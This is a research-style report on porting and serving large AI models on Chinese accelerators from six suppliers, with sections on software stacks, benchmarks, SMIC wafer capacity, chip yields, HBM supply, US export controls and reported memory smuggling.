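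The converted model may run but give worse answers. Computers round after each addition, so chips that add the same numbers in a different order get slightly different totals, and these differences can grow from layer to layer. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found variations of up to 9% in accuracy, partly because of the hardware. It also cites an Epoch AI test in which the same model, GLM-4.6, scored from about 0 to 85% on graduate-level science questions depending on which company served it. Rounding can't explain a score near zero, which more likely came from a serious mistake in how one company set up the model. Engineers look for such mistakes by comparing results layer by layer with those from a trusted system. Baidu supplies a tool for this, torch_xray, described in BestHub's *Accelerate LLM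 Deployment on Baidu Kunlun XPU with the Open‑Source vLLM‑Kunlun Plugin*.

Tuning comes last, and small details can affect speed. When Baidu's developers ported Qwen 3.5 to the P800, the main bottleneck was a line of code that set part of a cache to zero. BestHub's *How vLLM‑Kunlun Brings CUDA‑Like Inference to Kunlun XPU* reports that replacing it cut the wait for the first word by more than 20% on prompts of 4,000 tokens.

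### Why every new model brings some of the work back

Serving a model needs less software than training it. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) uses the common estimate that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token. Serving takes two, because it skips the backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights and needs its own kernels. Training also requires software to update the weights, save the state of the run and recover from failures across thousands of chips. Serving needs none of this, but it does need better cache management and more support for compressed number formats.

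Developers keep changing the parts of a model that are hardest to port. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and Su, 2026) describes the same problem on Huawei's chips, noting that each new model family introduces attention and routing variants that engineers must rework for the hardware.

Kunlunxin's developers had several such problems with Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to their notes in the *vLLM Kunlun* repository, two routing kernels could not handle more than 512 experts, and K3 has 896. The model also needed code for a new type of attention that keeps a running summary of earlier text, and that summary at first used too much memory. K3 labels its expert weights differently from other models, so the software failed to find the compression settings and treated the experts as uncompressed without reporting an error.

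A port that works on short prompts can still fail on long ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash ran out of memory on Nvidia's A800, a version of the A100 for China, because existing code converted a whole block of 8-bit numbers at once before multiplying it, and long prompts made the block too big. MetaInfer, the AI agent that also tuned the K100AI, fixed this by converting the numbers in small pieces as they were needed. The A800 dates from 2022 and has no arithmetic units for that 8-bit format, so owners of older Nvidia chips also have porting work to do.

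Porting has become much faster. Baidu's developers say that moving a model to a Chinese chip used to take three to four weeks. BestHub reports that they later adapted MiMo Flash V2 to the P800 in two days, including a new attention kernel, and matched its accuracy on a GPU. MiMo was a fairly easy case because the plug-in already supported more than 20 model families, and Kimi K3 probably took longer.

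### Imitating CUDA, following AMD or building a separate stack

Moore Threads and MetaX imitate CUDA, so their engineers can start from a model's CUDA code even for kernels too new to be in any supplier's library. Moore Threads' *vLLM MUSA* page says its compatibility layer runs CUDA code written for PyTorch with no changes. But the vLLM MUSA plug-in also contains patches that alter vLLM as it starts, so at least some of vLLM did need changing. MetaX is more cautious, describing the CUDA experience in vLLM-MetaX as "near-native".

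Hygon instead follows AMD's HIP, which helps more with getting a program running than with making it fast. *Opt4GPTQ* (2025), a study of 4-bit models in vLLM on Hygon's DCU, found that existing inference software underused the hardware and that compressed models had low throughput and long delays.

Cambricon and Kunlunxin have separate software stacks, so their engineers have to rewrite custom CUDA code, but they don't inherit choices that programmers made for Nvidia's hardware. T-Head is harder to classify, but Alibaba calls T-Head's Zhenwu chips GPUs, so their software is probably closer to CUDA than Cambricon's is.

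| Supplier | Approach | Serving framework | Public source code | Evidence of support for new models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Head | Own stack for a GPU | vLLM, through FlagOS | Zhenwu software stack | Kimi K3 in commercial service by August 2026 |
| Cambricon | Separate stack | vLLM plug-in | Apparently the plug-in | DeepSeek V3.2-Exp on release day |
| Kunlunxin | Separate stack | vLLM plug-in | Plug-in | MiMo Flash V2 in two days |
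| Hygon | Compatible with AMD's HIP | SGLang and vLLM | AMD's underlying software; Hygon's own part unclear | DeepSeek V4 Flash on an older chip; time unknown |
| Moore Threads | Imitates CUDA | vLLM plug-in | Plug-in | Qwen3.5 by February 2026 |
| MetaX | Imitates CUDA | vLLM plug-in | Plug-in | Time unknown |

Two of the fastest documented ports were to separate software stacks, without the help of CUDA compatibility. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports that DeepSeek V3.2-Exp supported Cambricon's and Huawei's chips on the day of its release. Cambricon must have had access to the model beforehand, so a supplier's relationship with the model's developer may matter more than whether its chips are CUDA-compatible, at least for models in high demand. CUDA compatibility should be more useful when the supplier gets no advance notice of a model.

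A public plug-in lets an outside engineer change how vLLM uses the chip, but it calls lower-level libraries that the supplier may keep private, a limit that the table doesn't show. The code that T-Head released in July may be more useful because it covers the software stack itself.

Plug-ins also have to keep up with vLLM. Moore Threads lists support for only one vLLM version, 0.20.0, while the main branch of FlagOS, a shared set of tools, uses 0.24.0. If a new model requires a later version than the plug-in supports, the operator must wait for an update or adapt the code.

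vLLM's official list of plug-ins used to be a poor guide to which ones existed. For version 0.10.2, the *Installation* page listed only one of the six, MetaX. In September 2025, someone asked for Cambricon to be added (vLLM, 2025), and Kunlunxin first released its plug-in that December.

### What outsiders have measured

These chips have had very little independent testing. The most useful public benchmark of model serving is probably InferenceX, run by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which publishes its test programs and the logs of every run. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, it tests chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI, but none from China. Of the 22 models it lists, 19 come from Chinese developers, including Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Anyone can run its coding-agent test against their own server and get a valid result in as little as 15 minutes of measured running.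 The suppliers could therefore produce comparable figures without waiting for SemiAnalysis to obtain their chips.

Golden and colleagues compared three GPU platforms with five other accelerators, again with no Chinese chip among them.

Research papers fill some of the gap, mostly with comparisons that answer a different question:

| Chip | Model and task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
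| Hygon K100AI | DeepSeek V4 Flash, serving one request with 128,000 tokens of context | First correct version on the same chip | First word after 140 seconds instead of 187 |
| Hygon K100AI | DeepSeek V4 Flash, serving eight requests with 32,000 tokens each | First correct version on the same chip | First word after 204 seconds instead of 268 |
| MetaX C550 | SpikingBrain-7B, training | Nvidia A800 | 23.4% of peak arithmetic used, against 25.8% |

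The K100AI results come from the MetaInfer study. Even after tuning, a user who sent a 128,000-token prompt would wait well over two minutes for the first word, which is too slow for most interactive uses. A stored cache would avoid repeating that wait at every later step. The K100AI is an older chip, so its results are weak evidence of what a BW1000 could do. The study also ran the model on Nvidia's A800, but its individual A800 results are for prompts of 1,000 or 2,000 tokens, so they don't allow a fair comparison.

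*SpikingBrain* (2025) compares a MetaX chip with Nvidia's A800. Its two utilization percentages refer to different peaks, but they can be converted to operations per second. The MetaX chip processed 1,558 tokens a second while training a model with 7 billion parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 65 trillion operations a second. An A800 using 25.8% of its peak of 312 trillion would perform about 80 trillion, so the MetaX chip ran at roughly four-fifths of the A800's speed. The MetaX run used older software because newer versions were not compatible, and it continued for more than two weeks without interruption. This is a respectable result for training a small model, but serving a frontier-scale model depends much more on memory bandwidth and on kernels for expert routing.

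Huawei's Ascend has been examined more closely. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) catalogues missing operators, numerical faults, immature compilation and failures when engineers combined several ways of splitting a model. Similar field studies of Cambricon's or Moore Threads' chips would be more useful than longer lists of supported models. Ríos and colleagues also consider release-day support on Chinese chips understudied.

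Speed measurements of commercial services can't show how well particular chips perform while operators keep their hardware secret. Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) says it serves GLM-5.3 Flash entirely on Chinese chips. Alderson notes in *What GLM-5.3 Flash running on Chinese hardware actually means* that the company named no chip maker and gave no throughput figures. Alderson also finds Zhipu's service noticeably slower than Western ones running the same weights, but this could be due to the chips, the software or the number of users sharing each copy of the model.

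### Does having six makes of chip waste capacity?

One argument against counting the six suppliers' chips together is that fragmentation wastes much of their combined capacity, since each make needs its own engineers, kernels and spare machines. The opposing argument is that porting now takes little work because of shared tools and a handful of popular open models.

Salaries are a minor part of the cost. If ten important models appear each year and a team of ten engineers needs four weeks to port each model to each of the six makes of chip, the work takes 240 team-weeks, or about 46 engineer-years. At a million yuan per engineer-year, that costs 46 million yuan, enough to buy about 770 chips at Cambricon's price of 60,000 yuan. T-Head, Cambricon and Kunlunxin together shipped about 497,000 chips in 2025. Even if ten operators each repeated all the work, their combined spending would buy only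 about 1.5% of that number at the same price.

Ports that run slowly cost far more. If a model runs at half its possible speed on 10,000 chips, the operator loses the equivalent of 5,000 chips, worth 300 million yuan. Experienced kernel engineers are scarce and will work first on the most popular models and the largest groups of chips, so fragmentation does the most damage to unusual models and small groups.

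Spare capacity is also a modest problem for a large operator. If a service averages 10,000 conversations at a time and users arrive independently, the number will typically vary by about 100, the square root of 10,000. A margin of three times that is 3% of capacity. If the operator splits the same users evenly among six separate pools, each with its own margin, the margins total about 7%. The extra 4% almost disappears if all six pools run the same model and new conversations can go to whichever has room. Most operators need a larger reserve for the busiest hours anyway, whether or not they split users among pools.

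A conversation is harder to move to another make of chip once it has begun, because the new chips may not be able to read the format of its KV cache. *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026) had to solve this problem to run prefill and decode on chips from different vendors. Unless the cache is converted, the new chips have to repeat the prefill. An operator can avoid this by keeping each conversation on one make of chip until it ends.

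Chips of different makes are harder to use together when an owner has only a few. In *How to run a model use heterogeneous GPUs*, a user with two Hygon DCUs and two Nvidia GPUs asked how to run one model on all four, and learned that vLLM doesn't support this directly. Systems that run prefill on one make of chip and decode on another usually need a full copy of the model on each, as in *HAWK* (2026), which uses GPUs for prefill and more specialised chips for decode. For the trillion-parameter model in the earlier examples, that could mean sixteen 96 GB chips for prefill and 24 BW1000s for decode. This might be difficult for a regional centre with a few dozen of each, though an owner with thousands could manage it easily.

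Research on such mixed systems is moving quickly. *Disaggregated Prefill and Decoding Inference System for Large Language Model Serving* (2025) presents a system that converts data between GPUs from different vendors and calculates how best to divide the work. *HBM Is Not All You Need* describes its system as the first to run across vendors on real hardware with different kinds of memory. For now, operators have the simpler option of assigning separate jobs to different makes of chip, which Cunningham notes is possible with scheduling platforms such as SenseTime's SenseCore and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's DeepLink.

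### How much the shared tools help

FlagOS tries to spare engineers the repeated work. Its main parts, according to the project, are a library of operators called FlagGems, a compiler for several makes of chip and a common communication library. FlagGems comes from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute. It uses Triton, a language in which engineers can write a kernel once and compile it for different chips. FlagOS's *vllm-plugin-FL* connects these parts to vLLM so that the same command can serve a model on different hardware.

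The plug-in lists four of the six suppliers as supported: T-Head, Hygon, Moore Threads and MetaX. An earlier support table in BAAI's *FlagScale* also included Cambricon and Kunlunxin. "Supported" may not mean ready to use. In May 2026, FlagOS still listed the set-up guides for MetaX, T-Head and Hygon as "TBD". Of the four, only Moore Threads had one.

The plug-in's list of about ten models includes GLM-5 and a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, but not DeepSeek V4 or any Kimi model. Its developers say it can in theory run any model in vLLM that has no unsupported operators. New frontier models are the most likely to have unsupported operators. The developers first supported Tencent's HY4 preview on Nvidia's H100 and had not validated it on any other chip. FlagOS has clearly made established models easier to run, but it has not yet been shown to move a new frontier-scale model to all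 the chips it supports at once.

DeepSeek wrote some of V3.2's kernels in TileLang, another language for portable kernels, so chip makers could compile that code instead of translating it from CUDA. Portable kernels still need tuning for each chip, because the best size for each piece of data depends on the chip's memory. If more developers publish kernels this way, suppliers with separate software stacks will gain the most.

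AI agents may reduce the work further. Gao and colleagues note that agents can already write, compile and time kernels by themselves. After fixing DeepSeek's model on the A800, MetaInfer reused what it had learned about the chip to adapt GLM-5.3 Flash, although it still had to write new code for that model's attention and experts. Each port to a chip should make the next one easier, and an agent can keep working on unpopular combinations of model and chip that no engineer has time for. However, GLM-5.3 Flash had only passed tests with short requests, so the agent had not finished the hardest part.

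Porting the most popular open models now costs little compared with the chips, because a supplier prepares each model once for all its customers. An operator with thousands of chips of one make loses little from fragmentation. The loss is larger for a model that only a few operators want, but nobody has measured it across the six suppliers.

### A model whose code was never published

All these tools depend on material that comes with an open model. Engineers porting the model can read its reference code, check their results against a working version and often start from the developer's released kernels. Someone who obtained only the weights of a secret model would have none of this.

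The names and sizes of the blocks of weights show much of a model's structure but don't fully determine its calculations. Engineers also need to know how attention treats earlier tokens, how the router chooses experts and how to interpret any compressed numbers. The service must split text into tokens the same way as during training and present conversations in the format the model learned. A mistake in any of these can produce nonsense or slightly worse answers, which are harder for engineers to detect.

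They would have no correct intermediate results to compare with, so they couldn't check the model layer by layer. This would hold back AI agents too, since MetaInfer tests its changes against outputs from a working implementation. Even if the thief also got the serving code, it might not be written for CUDA. Ríos and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have both been publicly associated with Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. CUDA compatibility would help much less with code written for Google's or Amazon's chips.

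These gaps would probably delay a skilled team but not stop it, because many models share the same basic design and published research describes most of the alternatives. In documented cases, getting an open model to run took two days to four weeks. A secret model would take longer, perhaps months if its design were unusual. Its holder couldn't rely on a public plug-in or on the suppliers' usual release-day work, and would have to tell a supplier's engineers about the model or do without their help. Each additional make of chip would add more of this work, so the holder would probably choose one or two makes and leave the rest of the combined fleet unused.

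## Shared limits: wafers, yields and memory

None of the six suppliers manufactures its own processors or memory. According to TrendForce, T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, Moore Threads and MetaX all mass-produce their best chips on SMIC's N+2 process, as do Huawei and the smaller designer Biren. Morgan Stanley, however, puts MetaX's latest chips on the older N+1 process. Hygon probably uses SMIC too. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's 7nm capacity as a more immediate problem for Chinese companies than their ability to design chips.

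Nearly all of these accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Three foreign companies dominate the HBM market, and American rules largely prevent them from selling it to China. When one chip company secures more wafers or memory, it usually leaves less for the others, so the companies are unlikely to meet all their production targets at once. Cambricon's plan for half a million chips in 2026 depended on wafers that its competitors also wanted.

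### Eight months from wafer to accelerator

Chips are made on wafers, which are discs of silicon 300 millimetres across. The factory builds the circuits in layers, using light to print each layer's pattern. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, which can print very fine patterns in a single exposure, but export controls keep these machines out of China. SMIC uses older machines, which need several exposures to print the finest patterns. Each extra exposure takes machine time and has to line up almost perfectly with the others.

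The factory then tests the wafer and cuts it into dies, the individual pieces of silicon. A packaging company mounts the working dies beside stacks of HBM, and the finished package goes onto a card.

JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about six months to turn a wafer into finished dies for Huawei, and that packaging and assembly take another two, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. TSMC takes 90 to 100 days for the wafer stage of a comparable process. 3DTested suggests that SMIC may have too few of the better lithography machines.

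At that pace, a card that reaches a customer in December 2026 began as a wafer in about April. Alibaba plans to start mass production of the V900 in the first quarter of 2027. If the factory starts the wafers then, the first large batches of cards will arrive between September and November. Suppliers can respond much faster to new memory, because they can turn stored processors into cards in about two months.

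### How much SMIC can make

SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces 7-nanometre-class processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (August 2026). Outside estimates of its capacity differ widely. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) forecast that SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this a conservative estimate.

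In February 2026 the newspaper Nikkei put China's output at less than 20,000 wafers, presumably per month, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). Nikkei counted output and SemiAnalysis counted capacity, which would explain some of the difference if SMIC had installed machines that were not yet fully productive, but probably not all of it.

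TrendForce says that SMIC has little room to expand because it can't freely import critical machines and spare parts, and that its switch to Chinese equipment has made production less stable. Patel and colleagues are more optimistic about SMIC's supplies because Japan and the Netherlands often adopt American equipment controls months late or not at all, and Chinese factories use the delay to order years' worth of machines.

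Yield is just as uncertain. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, put it at 20% for fully functional 7-nanometre chips, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. About 75% of Huawei's 910C accelerators then survived packaging. Designers can often switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest as a slower chip, so the usable share may be well above 20%.

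Yield falls sharply as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that a process with a 70% yield for 137 mm² phone processors would have a yield of only 12% for 800 mm² dies. By the same formula, the yield at 400 mm² would be about 35%. A wafer would then provide about eight accelerators with one 800 mm² die each, or 25 with two 400 mm² dies each, before packaging losses. Both designs use the same amount of silicon per accelerator, but a defect in the second ruins only a 400 mm² die.

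Huawei has moved to smaller dies with its Ascend 950, which has two of about 400 mm², compared with two of about 665 mm² in the 910C. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) suggests that Chinese companies could reach reasonable yields and large volumes by using small dies and advanced packaging. MetaX's C600 has two dies of 700 mm², so it gets much less of the yield benefit.

Die size also helps explain why most designers have stayed on N+2. SMIC's newer N+3 process packs transistors more densely but needs more exposures per layer. TrendForce estimated in December 2025 that yields on N+3 and the still newer N+4 were only about 20%, and considered N+2 the cheapest way to produce in volume. TechInsights took apart a small phone processor that SMIC had successfully made on N+3, but expected yields to be too low for large data-centre chips (*Can China even build data center AI chips?*,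 2026). Epoch AI reports that Huawei's Ascend 950 nevertheless uses N+3, which its smaller dies probably make possible.

### What 5,000 wafers a month would produce

Suppose SMIC gives 5,000 wafers a month to accelerators with dies of 700 mm². About 75 whole dies fit on a wafer. If 75% of the packages work, as in the estimate for Huawei, the results are:

| | 20% yield | 50% yield |
|---|---|---|
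| Working dies per wafer | 15 | 37 or 38 |
| Working dies per month | 75,000 | 187,500 |
| Finished accelerators per month, one die each | 56,000 | 141,000 |
| Finished accelerators per month, two dies each | 28,000 | 70,000 |
| HBM stacks used per month, six for each one-die accelerator | 450,000 | 1,125,000 |

Even at 20% yield, 5,000 wafers a month would produce about 675,000 one-die accelerators a year, more than T-Head, Cambricon and Kunlunxin together shipped in 2025. Those 5,000 wafers would be at most a third of Nikkei's lower figure, if the true number is at least 15,000.

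Memory would be much harder to find. The 20% case uses 5.4 million stacks of HBM a year, including those lost when packaging fails, and the 50% case uses 13.5 million. Patel and colleagues expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. Better yield would therefore add little to output unless memory supply grew too.

JP Morgan's forecast leads to a similar conclusion. The bank expected Huawei and Cambricon to get a combined 1.1 to 1.2 million large dies in 2026. Making them would take fewer than 7,000 wafers a month at 15 working dies per wafer.

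But phone processors also need SMIC's advanced process. About 460 phone processors of 137 mm² fit on a wafer, and about 320 of them would work at Epoch AI's 70% yield. Thirty million phones a year would therefore need some 7,800 wafers a month, more than the large dies for Huawei and Cambricon need. Server processors, including Hygon's, need wafers as well. These other products could create a shortage if Nikkei's figure is right, but a shortage is much less likely if SemiAnalysis is right about SMIC's capacity.

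### Are wafers or memory the tighter limit?

Patel and colleagues argued in September 2025 that memory was the bottleneck. They expected Huawei to run out of foreign HBM by the end of that year, while SMIC would have more than enough capacity to make Huawei's dies. They also noted that in trade talks, Chinese officials had asked Washington for looser controls on HBM but not for better access to TSMC or chip-making machines.

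TrendForce stressed wafer supply three months later, as did Liang and Li in July 2026. Their disagreement with SemiAnalysis is smaller than it looks, because SemiAnalysis was writing mostly about Huawei, which has the largest claim on SMIC's capacity, while TrendForce was asking whether Cambricon could triple its production in competition with Huawei and several others. SMIC could have enough wafers for Huawei and still have too few for Cambricon.

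Evidence from later in 2026 suggests that memory is the tighter limit for the group as a whole. Huawei, Cambricon and MetaX raised the prices of current or upcoming chips by 20 to 50% within two months, and people familiar with the increases blamed the cost of HBM, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. CXMT decided to begin producing HBM3E, the type of memory in MetaX's C600, even though only 20 to 30% of its output worked. It would probably not have done so if its customers could get the memory elsewhere at a normal price.

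Prices also suggest that memory is scarcer than wafers. HBM3E in China costs about eight times what it did a year earlier, while SMIC's average selling price rose by 5.7% in the second quarter of 2026. Morgan Stanley's cost estimate for the C600 implies a wafer price of about $9,000, or $600 per working die at 20% yield. A single stack of HBM3E costs $4,000. If wafers were the only shortage, chip designers could afford to pay far more for them.

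This comparison is imperfect because SMIC negotiates its prices and may ration advanced wafers without charging as much as buyers would pay, and because its average includes many older kinds of chip. SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter and could not meet all demand, but its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the increase came mostly from power-management and other supporting chips rather than GPUs.

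Wafers may later limit production more than memory does. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease considerably by 2028 as CXMT expands. If designers then give each chip more computing power for the same amount of memory, as Nvidia does, they will need more silicon. Wafers could already be the tighter limit for a small company with no firm allocation at SMIC.

### The American rules

Three sets of American rules affect the six suppliers' production most directly. One is the Entity List, which covers Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads. The foundry SMIC is also listed, which makes it harder for the company to buy equipment. CXMT was not listed in September 2025, which Patel and colleagues considered a serious gap in the controls.

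The foundry due-diligence rule of January 2025 applies to Chinese designers whether or not they are on the list, and largely stops TSMC and Samsung from making their advanced chips. 3DTested reports that Chinese companies still using TSMC now order simpler chips with up to 30 billion transistors, packaged by an approved company. Nvidia's A100, to which several of the six suppliers compare their chips, has 54 billion.

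The memory controls date from 2 December 2024, and suppliers had until the end of that month to comply fully. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, according to Patel and colleagues. Exporters need a licence for separate HBM stacks that carry more than 2 GB a second per square millimetre, according to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*. An HBM2e stack like those in the A100 carries about 400 GB a second over roughly 110 mm², which is about 3.6 GB a second per square millimetre. The limit therefore applies even to the older memory in T-Head's 810E and Hygon's BW1000.

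The rule makes an exception for HBM packaged with a processor, and officials judge these packages by the processor's performance. The exception applies only if the package's main function is processing, but smugglers were still exploiting it in November 2026. In December 2025, President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. This was the best-known easing of the controls, but it covered finished accelerators and gave Chinese designers no additional wafers or memory. Eddie Wu of Alibaba expects a new American export rule to affect the company in 2027.

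### Old stocks of memory

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the controls took full effect. Epoch AI assumes 80% went to Huawei, which leaves 2.6 million for everyone else. A 96 GB accelerator needs six 16 GB stacks, so the remaining stacks would be enough for about 430,000 accelerators before packaging losses, or 325,000 if a quarter of the packages fail.

T-Head, Cambricon and Kunlunxin shipped about 497,000 chips in 2025 alone. Some of these may have been older cards without HBM, and T-Head had probably bought memory for the 810E before the rush at the end of 2024. Even so, the non-Huawei share of the stockpile should have nearly run out by the start of 2026. The companies' continued growth suggests they had more memory than estimated or have found other sources.

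The large inventories MetaX and Cambricon have reported may explain part of the difference. Companies that still hold memory bought at the old prices now have a large cost advantage.

### The grey market

Some of the new supply comes from smugglers. One of them described the method to The Information, whose account TechRadar and other outlets summarise. The smuggler owns a chip-design company whose processors are too weak to need an export licence. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia mount these processors beside HBM from Samsung or SK hynix, and the packages go to Hong Kong as ordinary processors. Couriers carry them across the border to Shenzhen, where technicians heat the packages, pull off the memory and throw the processors away. The heat ruins many of the stacks, but the surviving ones sell for enough to make up for the loss.

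Morgan Stanley found that a 36 GB stack of HBM3e costs more than $4,000 on the grey market, up from about $500. A Shenzhen broker gave The Information similar figures, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole*. *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай* (2026) reports that brokers also sell memory taken from old Nvidia accelerators and surplus stock from cancelled projects. By May 2026, South Korean customs had found about $560 million of trade violations, more than in all of 2025. About a third involved strategic goods, a category that includes chips but is much broader than HBM.

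At these prices, the smaller suppliers can hardly compete with Huawei. Four of these stacks, enough for one C600, cost nearly twice as much as an average Cambricon chip but less than half as much as Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which the company quotes at more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). TechRadar reports that most of the smuggled HBM3E goes to Huawei's customers. Huawei has also told some customers to find their own memory for its next chip, the 960DT, so more buyers will enter the same market.

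The total volume of smuggled memory is very uncertain. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate, which it calls highly speculative, is that Huawei gets enough for 80,000 accelerators with 96 GB each. Epoch AI assumes this is 80% of the smuggled supply, which would leave the other chipmakers enough for about 20,000 in total.

### CXMT's first output

CXMT could eventually replace much of this trade. It has sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers, including T-Head and Cambricon, which could begin using the memory in commercial products in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reported in October 2026 that limited production would begin within two months. Only 20 to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E works, compared with about 70% of SK hynix's equivalent memory. One of Reuters'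 sources also said that CXMT's version performed more like the previous generation, HBM3, and would cost more than its foreign competitors'.

Slower memory would still help the six suppliers. The S5000 reads 1.6 TB a second from its memory, so even HBM3 could make a successor decode considerably faster. A chip designed for full HBM3E speed would have less bandwidth than expected with slower memory.

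Huawei is likely to get most of CXMT's output at first. In Epoch AI's model, it gets 75% in 2026, along with everything from XMC, a smaller memory maker. That would be enough for about 240,000 Huawei accelerators with 96 GB each. On the same assumptions, the remaining quarter of CXMT's output would be enough for about 70,000 accelerators of that size, or 47,000 with 144 GB.

Together with the smuggled memory, that is enough for about 90,000 accelerators from all the other Chinese suppliers. Cambricon alone probably sold at least 159,000 chips in the first nine months of 2026, so either the suppliers must be using a lot of old stock or the smuggling estimate is too low. CXMT's contribution may also be smaller than the model's figure. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported in November that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume, and that nobody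 had confirmed any production by XMC.

The model becomes more favourable to the smaller companies over time:

| End of year | CXMT wafers for HBM, per month | Huawei's assumed share | Wafers for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30,000 | 75% | 7,500 |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 70% | 16,500 |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 65% | 35,000 |

The wafer figures are SemiAnalysis forecasts, and the split between Huawei and its competitors is Epoch AI's assumption. If both are roughly right, the smaller suppliers will have nearly five times as much Chinese memory capacity at the end of 2028 as at the end of 2026. Higher yields would increase their supply further. CXMT must also finish its HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, which it aims to do by the end of 2026.

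### Accelerators without HBM

A designer can also avoid HBM. In July 2026 the Shanghai company Dongfang Suanxin announced the DF1000, an accelerator that uses only Chinese parts. It stacks ordinary memory chips and joins them with hybrid bonding, which connects copper pads directly and allows many more connections than solder does. ServerNews reports a claimed memory bandwidth of 6.4 TB a second, nearly twice the H100's, and a claimed speed of 520 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The processor is made on a 14-nanometre process, so the DF1000 wouldn't compete for N+2 wafers either.

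If sixteen DF1000s could hold the trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples, they could read its weights in about 10 milliseconds, three times as fast as the sixteen chips in the original calculation. But the announcement gives no memory capacity, so it is unclear whether sixteen would be enough.

Dongfang Suanxin also claims 500 tokens a second on Llama3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a memory bandwidth of 6.4 TB a second allows about 91 passes through the weights each second. The 500 tokens must therefore be a total for several users or several chips, unless the company used heavier compression or a method that produces more than one token per pass.

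Hybrid bonding is available in China. Epoch AI notes that the memory maker YMTC already uses it in storage chips and that American export controls don't cover most of the bonding machines it requires. Bonding memory to a hot processor in large numbers is harder, and Dongfang Suanxin has not yet shown that it can do this. The company plans a successor chip with 15 TB a second of bandwidth for around 2027.

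Designers could more easily use LPDDR, the memory found in phones, which Cambricon put in an earlier card. Epoch AI believes that Huawei's Ascend 950PR uses something similar, though Huawei calls it HBM. The 950PR has 128 GB of memory and reads 1.6 TB a second, half as fast as the 910C. Patel and colleagues had considered such memory unsuitable for serving large models at scale, but Huawei sells the 950PR mainly for prefill, where bandwidth matters less. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of them in 2026, which Epoch AI says is half of Huawei's expected accelerator output.

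The six suppliers could do the same and save their HBM for decode. But without fast links between the two kinds of card, moving the KV cache would cancel some of the benefit.

### Manufacture abroad through intermediaries

Huawei has shown how much a chip designer can gain by getting around the foundry controls. In 2024 it obtained about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. Patel and colleagues estimate that the wafers yielded more than 2.9 million accelerator dies. The two figures are consistent if TSMC charged about $10,000 per wafer. The money would then buy 50,000 wafers with about 80 dies each, or 4 million dies, and 2.9 million would be a 72% yield.

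SMIC would need about 180,000 wafers to make that many dies at a 20% yield, or nine months of China's advanced output by Nikkei's figure. A later teardown found TSMC dies in the Ascend 910C, which supports the claim that Huawei used them in its products.

Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has since used shell companies to get server processors and network switches from TSMC, and that it has had access to a 5-nanometre process. They give less evidence for this than for the earlier dies.

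We lack comparable evidence about the six suppliers. Several of them used TSMC or Samsung legally before the rules tightened, and some of Kunlunxin's P800s have foreign packaging, which is consistent with their coming from older stock. The six suppliers also benefit indirectly from Huawei's foreign supplies, because every processor Huawei gets from TSMC leaves more of SMIC's capacity for others. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's stock of TSMC accelerator dies to run out by about June 2026. If it did, Huawei now needs SMIC for nearly all of its new accelerators.

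### Who comes first at SMIC?

Huawei probably has the strongest claim on SMIC's advanced wafers. It orders the most, supplies China's most widely used domestic accelerators, and works with SMIC to improve SMIC's processes. JP Morgan expected Huawei to get 800,000 to 850,000 large dies from Chinese factories in 2026, and Cambricon to get 300,000 to 350,000.

The same forecast suggests that Huawei doesn't get all the supply it might want. JP Morgan expected Cambricon's supply to grow more than tenfold from 2025 and Huawei's by about a third. But the starting figure for Cambricon is doubtful. JP Morgan put the company's 2025 supply at only 25,000 to 30,000 large chips, while IDC counted about 116,000 accelerators delivered that year. Cambricon may have delivered processors left over from 2024, or JP Morgan may have underestimated Cambricon's share of SMIC's capacity.

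SMIC also has commercial reasons to serve several customers. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that demand from Chinese customers grew faster than SMIC's overall demand in the third quarter, and that the foundry adjusted its capacity to meet it. Zhao did not say which customers gained.

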